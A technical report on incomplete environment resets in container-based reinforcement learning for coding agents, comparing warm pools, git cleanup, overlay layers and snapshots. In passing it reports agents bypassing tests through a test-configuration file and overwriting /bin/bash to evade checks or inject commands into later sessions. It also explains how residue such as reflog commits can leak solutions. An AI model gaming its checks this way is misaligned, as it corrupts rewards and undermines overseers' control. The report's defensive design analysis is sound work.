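# Incomplete environment resets in container-based agent training

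## What a reset must restore, and why training systems reuse environments

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that operates a computer. It runs commands, edits files and reads the results until it stops or runs out of time. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, each attempt is an episode (or rollout), and the score is the reward.

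Every episode needs a computing environment for the agent to work in, and a training run needs thousands of them. A reset is what the training system does between episodes to return an environment to its intended starting state. It is incomplete if anything from earlier use remains when the next episode begins. This residue can give the agent a solution it did not work out, or make correct code fail a test, and in both cases the optimiser updates the model using a wrong score. The simple remedy is to start a new environment for each episode, but that takes seconds to minutes, so many operators reuse at least part of the old one.

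### One software task from start to reward

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies environments for training coding agents at Amazon. Each task consists of a written issue to resolve, a code repository at a fixed version (the base commit), a set of tests, and an image, which is a read-only file tree with the repository and the software it needs.

The service starts a container from the image. A container is a group of isolated processes with its own file tree, and it shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Amazon's machines run under Kubernetes, a cluster manager that starts containers in groups of one or more, called pods. Here each pod serves as one sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run.

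The policy runs outside the sandbox, on GPUs. It produces a command, a small server program in the sandbox executes it, and the output becomes input for the policy's next step. The shell stays alive between commands, so a variable that the agent sets or a web server that it starts in the background is still there many steps later. The agent needs this persistence within an episode, but the reset has to undo it before the next episode starts. In traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, waiting for the model took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime.

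When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, meaning the difference between the edited repository and the base commit. It applies the patch in a second sandbox from the same image, the grading sandbox, and runs the tests there. The results determine the reward, and the trainer releases both sandboxes. Only the patch crosses from one to the other, so a package that the agent installed along the way cannot affect the tests. (The patch can still carry trouble. One earlier agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and the trainer now leaves such files out.)

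In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open language models, each episode gets its own microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel) that starts fast. The tests run in the same microVM that the agent worked in, and the system destroys it afterwards. Everything the agent did is therefore still in place during grading, but none of it carries over to the next episode.

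The reward then goes into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one relative to the others. Yan and colleagues used groups of eight attempts, usually with four groups per model update. The comparison is valid only if all eight attempts started from the same environment state.

### Reset fidelity

Reinforcement learning theory defines a task partly by an initial state distribution, usually written ρ, from which each episode's starting state is drawn. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the standard framework assumes a new starting state can be drawn at will. Typical implementations do this thousands or millions of times, and the environment has to provide the mechanism. The paper is concerned with robots, where someone must reopen the door that the robot has just practised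 closing. For resets that a robot learns to perform by itself, *Leave no Trace* (2017) requires the distribution of final states to match the initial one, whatever state the reset starts from. This is demanding because the reset may start from states the designer never thought of.

The same condition carries over to sandboxes. Let Sₙ be the state of the environment at the start of episode n, let k be the task, and let h be everything that happened in episodes 1 to n−1. A perfect reset satisfies

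Pr(Sₙ = s | k, h) = ρₖ(s)

for every state s and every history h. Reset fidelity is how closely a real system comes to this. The equation makes two demands: the starting state must be the intended one for the task, and it must be statistically independent of the earlier episodes.

Episodes can be independent of each other and still start from the wrong state. If whoever prepared an environment left the reference solution in a temporary folder, every episode starts from the same compromised state, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. Cleaning up between episodes will not help, because the solution is part of the starting state.

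For most coding tasks, ρₖ is close to a single point, with a specific commit, specific packages and nothing else. It is never exactly a single point, because process numbers and clock readings differ at each start, so in practice the equation has to ignore differences that cannot affect the task. Deciding which differences to ignore takes judgement, which can be wrong. For example, a different time zone may look harmless but can change the result of a test that compares dates.

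Earlier episodes should influence episode n only through the model's weights, which training has updated in the meantime.

### The kinds of state involved

Repository files are the most obvious thing to restore, and the version-control program git has commands for this. `git reset` can return tracked files to a chosen commit, and `git clean` deletes untracked ones. Yan and colleagues note that the two together do not restore the whole environment. Even the repository's folder contains hooks, scripts that git runs automatically on certain events, which their system checks separately.

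A reset must also restore other files, including home directories, temporary folders, system configuration, and shared memory that Linux presents as a folder. Installed packages are files too, but they also change what later programs do. If one agent upgrades a library, the next agent's code imports the upgraded version without any warning. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *DeltaBox* that editing the model's conversation history does not remove such effects from disk.

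Running processes are easier to miss. A leftover server may still occupy a network port, or a background job may keep writing files. Dong and colleagues describe frameworks that reach the sandbox through a long-running helper process and undo an agent's work with git. Git restores the files but not the process, so the process's memory can hold the contents of files that no longer exist. This matters even more for agents that use browsers and desktop programs. In *BunshinRL*, a system for copying live sandboxes, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) note that copying only the files misses the state of the running applications.

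Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start. One of them, the search path, determines which program runs when someone types a command, so a small change to it can make later commands run different programs.

In *Firepool*, which describes LinkedIn's system for sharing out GPU sandboxes, Goyal, Jha and colleagues (2026) warn that blind reuse carries files, shared memory or credentials from one job to the next. Credentials are the tokens and keys that let a job reach other services. Unlike a leftover file, a leftover credential may give the next agent access to systems that its task never required.

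The last kind of state is held in stores outside the sandbox, such as databases, package mirrors and remote services. Huang and colleagues write that restoring a local workspace "cannot undo effects outside its boundary", and deleting the workspace cannot undo them either. Two episodes running at the same time can also interfere with each other through a shared store, even though no reset takes place between them.

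### What a fresh start costs

Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, about 26,000 per run. Demand came in bursts. In one group of runs, requests averaged 1.8 a second and peaked at 132. Yan and colleagues measured sandbox start times in a set of re-gradings with images of 1.3–8.4 GB. The median was 17.4 seconds when the machine had to pull the image over the network and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. They did not assign these cases at random, but the gap remained when they compared starts of the same image. If anything, the median for pulls is too low, because the comparison left out 359 further sandboxes that had longer pulls but no grading record.

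DeepSeek runs sandboxes at a larger scale. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day in a single unit of nearly 160 machines, with around 380,000 alive at the peak. A single job may request 32,000 sandboxes. Keeping images on each machine helps little there, because the images used in one week totaled more than 130 TB and the median container image served only three sandboxes within a job.

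Pods with GPUs take longer to start. At LinkedIn, a GPU pod takes 20–35 seconds to start when its image is already on the machine, and minutes when it isn't. The median in Goyal and colleagues' breakdown is 22.1 seconds. Setup steps that the platform runs in every production pod take 14 seconds of that, including 5 seconds to fetch credentials. When eight pods started together on one machine, the time until they were ready rose from about 20 seconds to nearly 50. Reusing a pod skips the whole startup process, including the credential fetch.

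Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that one extra second per episode adds 278 worker-hours over a million episodes. By the same arithmetic, Sandman's 13.3-second gap adds about 3,700 worker-hours. The authors work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, so they have an interest in the subject, but researchers without that interest have found the same kind of delay. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, timed training on software tasks in *RollArt*. Starting environments took 15% of an average 366-second iteration when all went well. In iterations where environments timed out, it took 78% of the rollout time, and in production such failures occurred about once every ten iterations.

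The gain from reuse depends heavily on job length, so the pressure to reuse environments is strong for short tool calls and GPU jobs but much weaker for long coding episodes. Goyal and colleagues found that loops of short jobs finished 10.8 to 13 times faster with warm pods than with a new pod for every job. Those jobs lasted between half a second and four seconds and competed for two GPUs, which is close to the best case for reuse. In their CPU tests, the speedup fell below 1.1 times once jobs ran longer than about 100 to 200 seconds. Software episodes are often longer than that, and the median container at DeepSeek lasts about 17 minutes. At Amazon, where the model trains on finished episodes while others are still running, waiting for new grading sandboxes took 4.5 to 6.8% of training-step time, and waiting for the agents' own sandboxes took at most 0.9%. Amazon creates sandboxes on demand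 by default and offers optional reuse only for grading.

### Replace, restore or clean

An operator can reset an environment by replacing it, restoring it from a saved state, or cleaning it in place. Many systems combine these methods, and the operator has to trust something different with each one.

Replacement means discarding the old sandbox and starting a new one from the image. The new sandbox can be started early, as long as no job has used it. The operator has to trust that the image is correct and that the old sandbox shared nothing writable with the new one. Yan and colleagues, however, found that six of the 23 tasks in a 20-step test run had images that already contained edits to the repository. The grader had to revert those edits in 165 of 640 gradings before the agent's patch would apply. Replacement can also be done without containers. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) copies the repository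 from a local cache, sets it to the right commit and unpacks a ready-made Python installation, so the operator has to trust the cache instead of an image.

Restoration starts from a snapshot, a saved state of the disk and sometimes of memory too. *Rufus-Air* prepares one for every task before training, so that a new sandbox resumes in seconds with its software already running. Dong and colleagues put the usual restore time for a Firecracker microVM at 120–700 milliseconds and report a mean of 1.86 milliseconds for their own system. The operator trusts that the snapshot is complete and was clean when taken. Files and memory must also come from the same moment, or the disk will not match what a resumed process holds in memory. Any mistake in the snapshot reaches every episode that starts from it. At DeepSeek, where agents build many of the training environments, the platform removes leftovers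 from that work before saving, so that reference answers do not end up in the image.

Cleaning keeps the used sandbox and tries to remove what the last job left. Firepool's reset takes about 9 milliseconds after a well-behaved job, against 22 seconds or more for a new pod. But cleaning removes only what its author thought to include, so it can miss unanticipated changes that replacement would discard with everything else in the sandbox. Designers account for this in different ways. Firepool deletes the pod if it cannot confirm that every old process is gone. Sandman compares the sandbox with a record from its creation, but only for the items in that record. For short, stateless function calls, DSec runs each task in an existing container and follows it with what Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek call "best-effort cleanup of task state".

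Cleaning from inside the sandbox also relies on programs that the previous agent may have altered. At DeepSeek, agents looking for answers tried to get around checks or insert commands into later sessions by overwriting `/bin/bash`, the shell that the platform used for some operations.

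## Warm pools and cleaning a used container

A warm pool is a stock of environments kept ready for future jobs. An operator can fill it by prewarming, which means starting an environment early and leaving it idle until a job arrives, or by recycling, which means returning an environment to the pool after a job ends. Both methods let the next job start almost immediately, but only a recycled environment can carry residue from an earlier job. Published figures for "warm" starts often mix prewarmed and recycled environments.

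### Pools that never take a sandbox back

The clearest example of prewarming alone is agent-sandbox, an open-source extension of Kubernetes for running AI agents. An operator writes a template that fixes the image and resources, and the system keeps a chosen number of sandboxes running from it. According to Kubernetes (2026), when a job files a claim for a sandbox, the controller (the program that manages the pool) immediately assigns it a prewarmed one. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* gives the wait as milliseconds, while Google Cloud, which offers the system on its managed clusters, gives it as less than one second. The project is partly aimed at training, and Kubernetes has a reinforcement learning example with a loader for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

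According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, a claim takes the sandbox out of the pool, and the pool starts a replacement. When the claim expires, the controller deletes the sandbox and its pod. One setting keeps the claim's record but not the container. The field-by-field reference lists no operation for returning a used sandbox to the pool. Google Cloud writes that the system can "reuse existing Sandboxes or allocate from a pool", which is probably loose wording, but an operator who depends on sandboxes not being reused should test this.

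The protection applies to each claim, and a claim can span several episodes. If a trainer runs five episodes in one claim, the trainer is reusing the container, and the pool does not clean or replace it between episodes.

A new container can also inherit old state from a persistent volume, a disk that exists apart from the container. In an example in Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage*, the user deletes a sandbox, starts a new one with the same volume, and reads a file that the old sandbox wrote. People need this feature to resume their work, but in training, two episodes configured with the same volume would share its contents even though each gets a new container. Kubernetes cannot attach a volume to a prewarmed pod without restarting it, so one example from Kubernetes mounts a single shared volume into the pods after they start. One agent can then use up the storage space for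 all the others.

Even with no storage attached, a prewarmed sandbox can be out of date. Suppose an operator finds a reference solution in the image and changes the template to use a corrected image. By default, agent-sandbox leaves unclaimed sandboxes from the old template in the pool, and jobs keep receiving them until none are left. With the `Recreate` setting, the controller deletes the outdated sandboxes immediately.

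### Matching a request to an environment

A pool is useful only if it holds an environment that suits the job. Amazon's Sandman has an optional pool that matches pods to requests by image and base commit. Before handing over a pod, it also checks that the pod's CPU, memory and workspace settings fit the request and that the pod still responds. In their training runs, Yan and colleagues named every image by its digest, a fingerprint of the exact contents. An image tag such as `latest` can be reassigned to a new version while the pool still holds pods from the old one.

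Exact matching makes it likely that a job gets what it requested, but it splits the pool into many small groups of pods. One Sandman experiment kept two pods ready for each image and trained on 88 tasks, each with its own image, so a full pool would hold 176 idle pods. At DeepSeek, where a typical image serves only a few sandboxes per job, a ready pod would be unlikely to get enough use to justify keeping it ready.

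LinkedIn's Firepool takes the opposite approach and starts all pods for one type of hardware from the same base image. Each job brings its own code, which the pod unpacks in about 0.4 seconds. If the job needs more Python libraries, the pod installs them when the caller's first job arrives. Goyal and colleagues simulated 64 environments to test the effect of sharing a pool. With a separate pool for each environment, the share of rollouts that found a ready pod fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the pools together held 2.15 times the capacity of a single pool that was always full, compared with 1.06 times for one shared pool.

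This convenience makes the reset harder because the system has to remove what it added to the generic pod for the job, as well as undo the job's own changes. If the pod had started with everything it needed, the system would only have to undo the job's changes. Firepool shows that some of the system's additions stay after the reset.

Firepool also chooses pods based on who used them last. It looks first for an idle pod that the same caller has used before, then for an idle pod that nobody has used, then for a standby pod (one waiting on a GPU that is still busy), and starts a new pod only if it finds none of these. Reusing the caller's old pod saves time because the pod already has the caller's libraries and cached files, but an operator who cared most about reset fidelity would reverse the first two steps.

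In agent-sandbox, a claim specifies which pool to use. If the claim also sets its own environment variables or volumes, the controller starts a new sandbox because it cannot add them to a running pod.

### What git undoes after one episode

Many resets of coding environments rely on git, so it helps to follow one episode through. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a small web client and changes four things:

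- It edits `client.py`, a file that git tracks.
- It writes `repro.py`, a script that reproduces the bug, and never adds it to git.
- It upgrades the `requests` library, which lives in the container's Python installation, outside the repository.
- It adds the line `*.tmp` to `~/.config/git/ignore`, a file in its home directory that tells git which files to ignore in every repository.

A cleanup script then runs `git reset --hard` with the base commit, followed by `git clean -fd`.

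| Change | After `git reset --hard` | After `git clean -fd` |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to `client.py` | undone | undone |
| New file `repro.py` | still there | deleted |
| Upgraded `requests` library | still there | still there |
| New line in the home directory | still there | still there |

`git status` would now report nothing to commit, but the next episode imports the upgraded library. If its task is to work around a bug in the old version, the tests may pass before the agent has done anything.

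The leftover line in the home directory also affects later resets. It makes Git ignore `out.tmp`, and `git clean -fd` skips ignored files. If the next agent writes its notes to that file, the cleanup will leave them for the agent after that.

With the `-x` option, `git clean` also deletes ignored files. These usually include build products, some of which the image may need, such as compiled modules that the tests import. Deleting them can break the next episode. The script's author therefore has to leave residue, delete part of the intended starting state, or list exceptions for each repository.

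If an agent commits its work, `git reset --hard` moves the branch back to the base commit but leaves the agent's commit in git's storage. The reflog, git's record of where the branch has pointed, still lists that commit, so the next agent could recover the whole patch with one or two commands.

The base commit may be the wrong target for a reset. As the first section described, some of Sandman's images already contained edits to the repository. Resetting to the base commit removes those edits too, so the result matches git's history but not the image. An early version of Yan and colleagues' check relied on git's status report, so it missed further changes to files that were already modified in the image, and it sometimes restored those files incorrectly. They fixed this by recording the files' contents and restoring the exact bytes. In another incident, the reset deleted the task's repository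 when it wiped the workspace, so the pool had to supply a new pod each time.

### Firepool's four rules

Firepool's rules mostly limit which later jobs can encounter what earlier jobs left in a container. They are not designed to return the container to its exact starting state. Goyal and colleagues designed them for clusters shared by many teams, and the rules protect teams from each other better than they protect one episode from the next.

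Under the first rule, a used pod goes only to the caller that used it last. When a job ends, the broker (the program that assigns pods) holds the pod for that caller for a set time, so that the next step of the same loop can reuse it. If the hold runs out, the broker deletes the pod. It may also delete the pod early when other jobs are waiting and the pool is full. In a test with three callers working at once, no pod moved from one caller to another. This rule offers little protection in training, because a trainer that submits all its episodes under one identity counts as a single caller, so its episodes can reuse one another's pods.

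The second rule deals with sessions. A caller can tag jobs that belong together, and jobs with the same caller, queue and tag share a warm pod. When a job with a new tag arrives, it may run once on the old pod to avoid a wait, and the broker then deletes that pod.

Suppose each episode is a session, and episode 1 ends on pod P. The first job of episode 2 can still run on P, and later jobs get another pod. State from one session can therefore reach only one job of the same caller's next session, but one job can be enough to leak a solution. If the job's first command lists a folder and an old solution appears in the output, that solution stays in the policy's context for the rest of the episode.

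The limit also depends on how the caller uses tags. In the benchmark where reinforcement learning loops finished 10.8 times faster, each caller kept one tag throughout, so its rollouts, evaluations and policy updates all counted as one session. The rule therefore never required the broker to delete a pod between episodes. The jobs were timed placeholders, so residue could not affect their results. A trainer that used this setting with real agents would rely on the cleaning step alone to remove residue between episodes.

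That cleaning step is the third rule. A small program in the pod kills every process the job started and checks the kernel's process list to confirm they are gone. The processes release their GPU memory when they exit. The program then empties the job's code folder, the shared memory, some GPU accounting files and any volume the operator has marked for wiping. If it cannot confirm a clean result, the broker deletes the pod.

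The fourth rule requires callers to prove their identity with a token from the cluster or a trusted identity service. The first rule depends on this, since anyone who could pose as another caller could receive that caller's used pods. The broker also filters out environment variables that could alter the in-pod program or change how the job loads its software.

If the web client's repository arrived as the job's code package, the edited file, the new script and git's own storage all disappear, because the program empties the whole folder and the next job brings a fresh copy. Firepool therefore cleans the repository more thoroughly than git does. The line in the home directory stays unless that directory is on a volume marked for wiping.

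Firepool also installs and upgrades Python libraries in place and keeps them until the pod retires. If one job lists libraries A and B and the next lists only A, the next job can still import B. Its code may then work on the recycled pod and fail on a new one. To avoid repeating installations, the pod keeps a marker with a fingerprint of the last requirements list it installed completely. If an agent runs `pip` itself, the marker doesn't change, so the next job with the same list would skip the installation and get the agent's version of the library. Goyal and colleagues tell callers who need a clean environment to request a single-use pod.

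### How well Firepool's reset works

The reset is quick. Goyal and colleagues ran 130 trials on one pod in a local test cluster:

| What the job left | Reset time |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 9.3 ms |
| Leftover processes | about 110 ms |
| 10,000 scratch files | 187 ms |
| 8 GiB in shared memory | 1.35 s |
| All of the last three together | 1.67 s |

Even the worst case takes less than a tenth of the 22 seconds that a new GPU pod needs.

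They also planted residue that the program could not remove. In all five trials, the program reported the failure, the broker replaced the pod, and the next job ran on the new pod without error. This is good evidence that Firepool handles a failed cleanup safely, though five trials is a small sample. The trials did not cover state that the program never tries to remove. An upgraded library, for example, would not trigger a replacement, because the program leaves it in place by design.

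In production, Firepool served 94.7% of 3,206 pod requests from warm or standby pods during a sampled 14-hour peak period. This figure counts both recycled pods and pods that no job had used, so it does not show how many jobs ran in recycled pods.

The standby pods are the most interesting part of the design for reset fidelity, because they let a job start in an unused pod almost as quickly as in a recycled one. Up to three standby pods share a GPU with the active pod, holding no GPU memory and running only the small in-pod program. When the active job's processes have exited, one standby takes over the GPU. In a benchmark that gave every job a new tag, jobs that could not use an existing idle pod waited a median of 51 seconds without standby pods and 0.94 seconds with them. Standby pods served 101 of 117 such handovers. For single-GPU jobs, this removes most of the reason to give a new session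 a used pod.

Without enough standby pods, operators are strongly tempted to relax the second rule. They can turn the tag into a preference, so that a job favours the pod its session used before but a new session does not cause a deletion. Goyal and colleagues found that strict retirement kept only about half of multi-step jobs warm. With the preference setting and a faster dispatcher, the share rose to 99%, and pods created per test run fell from 28.9 to 2.5. The faster setting also removes the limit of one job, so leftovers can pass through many sessions of the same caller.

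### Sandman's grading pool

Sandman recycles only grading pods, and only if the operator turns this on. This is a cautious way to start because no agent works interactively in a grading pod, although the tests do run the agent's code there.

The pool reuses each grading pod at most eight times. Between uses, it compares the pod with a record of its state at startup and deletes the pod if it cannot restore that state. It also retires a pod that gives no result, or a result that contradicts an earlier one for the same patch and tests.

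Yan and colleagues compared this with a pool of prewarmed pods that each served one grading. In three pairs of training runs, recycling reduced the number of pods created per grading by 29% (95% confidence interval 22 to 36%). Training did not become measurably faster. The average time per step changed by +3.0 seconds (interval −15.5 to +21.6).

Recycling pods reduced the number of creations but not the pod-hours used, because a recycled pod reserves its full CPU and memory while it waits for the next patch. In a replay of eight recorded workloads under different policies, creating every grading pod on demand used the fewest pod-hours. Single-use prewarming used more, and recycling used 2 to 60% more than single-use prewarming.

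Prewarming alone had similar results. It cut the typical wait for a grading pod from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, and 93 to 96% of gradings found a ready pod. But it raised total reserved CPU-hours to 2.46 times the on-demand level and had no clear effect on training speed after the first step. Much of the extra reserved time came from pods that waited up to 35 minutes for a request. In replays that limited this wait to five minutes, the pool still met 94.5 to 97.7% of requests, with about half the idle time.

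A pool can even increase waiting times if it is too small. In another experiment, the pool held at most 32 pods and could add only 0.3 pods a second. About half of the gradings then had to wait for a new pod, typically for 38.6 seconds. The median wait over all gradings was 7.8 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds in the runs without the pool.

Recycling can also repeat a fault that was there from the start. Yan and colleagues describe a pod that was defective before its first use, for reasons they never found. The pool reused it three times, so four patches wrongly received a score of zero. With single-use pods, the same defect could have affected only one grading.

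### DeepSeek's function containers

DSec uses a service named FnCall to run short function calls in existing containers. Typical tasks are programming-contest problems, compilation and tests of GPU code. A small set of containers handles many such tasks.

Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek do not list what the "best-effort cleanup" after each task removes or say what the service does when the cleanup fails. They describe the tasks as stateless, but a model-written program can still save a file, change a setting or start a process, even when the task doesn't call for it. If the cleanup misses something, the next program to run in that container could find it.

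The researchers rate FnCall lowest for isolation among DSec's four kinds of sandbox. Its containers run inside virtual machines, which put another barrier between untrusted code and the physical host, but that barrier doesn't separate two tasks that use the same container one after the other.

The choice is still understandable, because a contest solution may run for a fraction of a second and even a fast container start would take longer. For the same reason, FnCall runs GPU benchmarks in Python processes that it keeps ready with their libraries already loaded. DeepSeek uses ordinary containers for software engineering, where agents install packages and edit files over many steps.

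### When reuse is worth it

Ready environments help short jobs far more than long ones, as the first section noted, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Let L be the length of a job, c the wait for a new environment and w the wait for a ready one. The speedup for one job is

(L + c) / (L + w).

On LinkedIn's GPU machines, c is about 22.1 seconds and w is about 0.6 seconds. With a ready pod, a 2-second job finishes 9.3 times faster and a 200-second job 1.11 times faster. A 17-minute job, which matches the median lifetime of a DeepSeek container, finishes 1.02 times faster. The formula leaves out queues, so it understates the gain when many jobs compete for a few GPUs.

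A prewarmed pod and a recycled one give the same w, because the formula does not depend on whether an earlier job has used the environment. The large speedups in the literature therefore support keeping an environment ready, which an operator can usually do without recycling.

Recycling has an advantage over prewarming when jobs arrive faster than the system can start replacements. If a loop sends a job every 2 seconds and a new pod takes 22 seconds to start, the system must have 11 pods starting at any moment to give every job an unused one. That may be easy with CPU containers but impossible with two GPUs, unless standby pods can share them.

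Creating pods can also strain the cluster. In one of Amazon's production campaigns, about 9% of attempts to start an agent session failed, nearly all because of unreachable admission webhooks, the services that must approve each new pod. Recycling reduces the number of approvals needed. Amazon instead spaced out the requests and ran more copies of the approval service, and in a later test none of 38,377 creations met an admission error.

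Keeping pods ready uses extra GPU time. Goyal and colleagues compared recycling with a policy that gave each job a new tag. Recycling used 12.3 GPU-seconds per job, about 15% more than the other policy's 10.7, but the agents' loops finished 3.6 times faster. Most of the GPU time went to pods that sat idle, reserved for their caller, while the model generated its output. In simulations, keeping idle pods for 60 to 120 seconds needed roughly half to two-thirds of the capacity of a pool that was always full. Keeping them for 900 seconds needed more capacity than the full pool, because every burst of requests left extra pods behind.

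These comparisons measure time and hardware use but not the harm from wrong rewards, so they overstate the value of recycling containers wherever leftover state could change a result.

For multi-step agents, container reuse is easiest to justify within a single episode, where state has to persist anyway. A Firepool session that lasts exactly one episode allows this. The trainer can then request a single-use pod for the first job of the next episode, which closes the gap left by the second rule. It can do the same for grading. A software episode lasts many minutes and its reward depends on a clean test run, so saving a few seconds by grading in a recycled container is rarely worth the risk.

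## Copy-on-write layers and snapshots

A cleanup script works only if its author knows where agents leave their changes. Copy-on-write storage removes that requirement by keeping the original data read-only and sending every change to a separate place, which the operator can throw away. Container images have long worked this way on disk, and newer systems extend the method to the memory of running programs.

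### How a layered file system works

Most Linux containers get their files through overlayfs, a part of the kernel that presents several directory trees as one. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, describes a stack with one or more lower layers and a single upper layer on top. In a container, the lower layers hold the image, and all writes go to the upper layer. Programs see only the merged tree, which follows these rules:

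- If both layers have a file at the same path, programs see the upper one. If both have a directory there, programs see the contents of both.
- When a program first opens a lower file for writing, the kernel copies the file to the upper layer. From then on, programs use the copy.
- When a program deletes a lower file, the kernel leaves the file alone and puts a whiteout in the upper layer. A whiteout is a marker that hides the file of the same name below it.
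- When a program deletes a directory and creates a new one with the same name, the kernel marks the new one as opaque, which hides everything in the old one.

Suppose the agent from the previous section makes its four changes to the web client again and also deletes a slow test. With shortened paths, the two layers then look like this:

```
lower layer (image)           upper layer (this episode)

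/repo/client.py               /repo/client.py           edited copy
                              /repo/repro.py            new file
/repo/tests/test_slow.py      /repo/tests/test_slow.py  whiteout
/lib/requests/  (old)         /lib/requests/            opaque, new version
/home/.config/git/ignore      /home/.config/git/ignore  edited copy
```

After the episode, the operator stops the container's processes, deletes the upper layer and mounts the same lower layer under an empty one. The merged tree then matches the image again. The slow test and the old library reappear, since the whiteout for the test is gone and nothing hides the library. Any commit the agent made disappears too, because git keeps commits and the reflog in ordinary files inside the repository.

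This works only if the new upper layer is empty. Unless certain options are on, the kernel accepts an upper layer that was previously mounted with a different image. If an operator corrects `client.py` in the image but keeps the old upper layer, the container will still use the agent's version, because the file in the upper layer hides the corrected one. Sharing an upper layer between two running containers is also unsafe, since Brown calls the resulting behaviour undefined.

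### What stays after the upper layer is gone

Overlayfs manages only the directory tree it merges. Persistent volumes appear in that tree but are stored separately, so they keep whatever an agent writes to them. The shared-memory folder, `/dev/shm`, is also separate, and its files stay until someone deletes them or removes the mount.

Running processes also survive, and they have to end before the reset can proceed. Dong and colleagues explain that standard overlayfs fixes its layers when it mounts the tree, and an operator cannot swap them while a process still has a file or working directory open there.

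The kernel is also outside the tree, so a new upper layer will not reverse a kernel setting that a privileged process changed or repair a crashed kernel. At DeepSeek, one agent ran an ordinary `grep` search over every file from the root directory down. According to Huang and colleagues, the search read a special kernel file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

Some writes come from the platform rather than the agent. DeepSeek's platform records what each command prints, and when an agent ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, the recording grew to tens of gigabytes. If a platform keeps such records outside the sandbox's tree, the operator has to delete them separately or block later agents from reading them.

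### DeepSeek's base, workspace and toolkit layers

DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform, builds each container's file tree from three kinds of read-only layer. The base image, at the bottom, holds the operating system and language tools. The workspace, above it, holds the task's repository and dependencies. The layers above that are toolkits, such as the software that connects the agent to its tools. DSec adds an empty upper layer for each sandbox.

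Because the layers are separate, DeepSeek can update a toolkit by rebuilding only that toolkit. If each task had one combined image, DeepSeek would have to rebuild every image that contained the toolkit. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, and the platform served 103 toolkits.

However, a task's starting state now depends on the versions of several layers. A toolkit file hides a workspace file at the same path, and one toolkit update can change the starting state of thousands of tasks whose repositories have not changed. A trainer has to fix the version of every layer to give all attempts in a group the same starting state.

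DeepSeek stores these layers in EROFS, a read-only file-system format, so even an agent with administrator rights cannot change them through the mounted tree. To keep the stacks short, the platform merges neighbouring layers in advance, up to a limit of about 3 GB, and preserves their whiteouts. If the merge dropped a whiteout, a file deleted during the environment build could reappear in every new sandbox.

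MicroVMs use a similar stack inside the guest, the system that runs in the virtual machine. Docker, a common program for managing containers, cannot use its usual storage method on top of overlayfs, so microVMs for agents that run Docker also get a separate writable disk for Docker's data. Emptying the upper layer would not clear this disk. DSec releases a sandbox's local storage when the sandbox stops, but an operator who reused such a microVM would have to reset both the upper layer and the disk.

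Layers can also save time. In a test by Huang and colleagues, a workload took 45 minutes when sandboxes mounted their workspace and toolkits as layers, and 79 minutes when each sandbox unpacked them from an archive.

### Residue inside the saved state

An empty upper layer restores the lower layers exactly, including anything that should not be in them. At DeepSeek, the agents that build training environments use a function named `pack_diff` to save the sandbox's disk changes as a snapshot that other sandboxes can start from. The platform removes leftover build data that could include a reference answer. The building agents and the agents in training also use separate accounts.

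The platform has to remove this data before saving the snapshot. If the answer is only in the writable layer, deleting it there is enough. If an earlier snapshot already contains the answer, deleting it only adds a whiteout, and anyone with direct access to the layer below can still read the file. Huang and colleagues evaluated the platform's performance but not this removal step, so they give no figure for how often an answer remains after it.

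Amazon does have figures for a less serious fault, the image edits that Sandman's grader had to revert in 165 of 640 gradings. They cause trouble because of how the trainer passes on an agent's work. Suppose the image changes a line in `setup.cfg` from A to B, and the agent fixes `client.py`:

1. The trainer compares the agent's repository with the base commit, so the patch contains both changes.
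2. The grading sandbox starts from the same image, where the line already reads B.
3. The program that applies the patch looks for A, does not find it, and rejects the patch.

The grader then identifies which edits came with the image, reverts them and tries again. In the validation run that Yan and colleagues describe, all 640 patches eventually applied. A patch that never applies scores zero, so without the second try about 26% of the gradings would have been zeros, however good the agent's fix was. The policy solved 43% of attempts on the six affected tasks and 66% on the other 17, but the run had no control group, and the six tasks may be harder.

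Amazon's check before training would have missed this fault. It grades the reference solution and an empty patch, both of which are stored patches, so it never runs the comparison that picks up the image's edits.

### Snapshots that include memory

Software in a sandbox can take a long time to start, so some platforms save a snapshot of it while it is running. A snapshot from Firecracker, an open-source program for running microVMs, consists of separate files for the guest's memory, the state of its virtual hardware, and its disks. Users manage the disk files themselves. If they restore the memory but reuse a disk that an earlier episode wrote to, that episode's files will still be on the disk.

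Firecracker loads each page of the memory file (a small block, usually 4 KB) only when the guest first uses it. It keeps the guest's changes in a private copy, much as overlayfs does for files. The memory file stays unchanged, so many microVMs can start from it.

The snapshot also brings back every process that was running. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, which documents a microVM service built on Firecracker, lists background processes among them. If an environment builder left a helper process running with the reference answer in its memory, every restored sandbox would contain the answer, even if the builder had deleted all the files.

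DSec uses memory snapshots to pause microVMs. When a training job loses its GPUs, DSec saves each microVM, stops it to free memory, and restores it when the next request arrives. It restores each snapshot only once, but training often requires restoring the same snapshot several times. If a trainer starts eight attempts from one snapshot, all eight machines have values that only one machine should have.

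### Values that clones should not share

Brooker (2022) points out that such clones start with the same memory and even the same CPU registers. This breaks programs that depend on unique values. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) gives the example of request IDs: two clones can generate the same ID, and a shared database may then confuse their records. (Any secrets in memory also end up in the snapshot file.)

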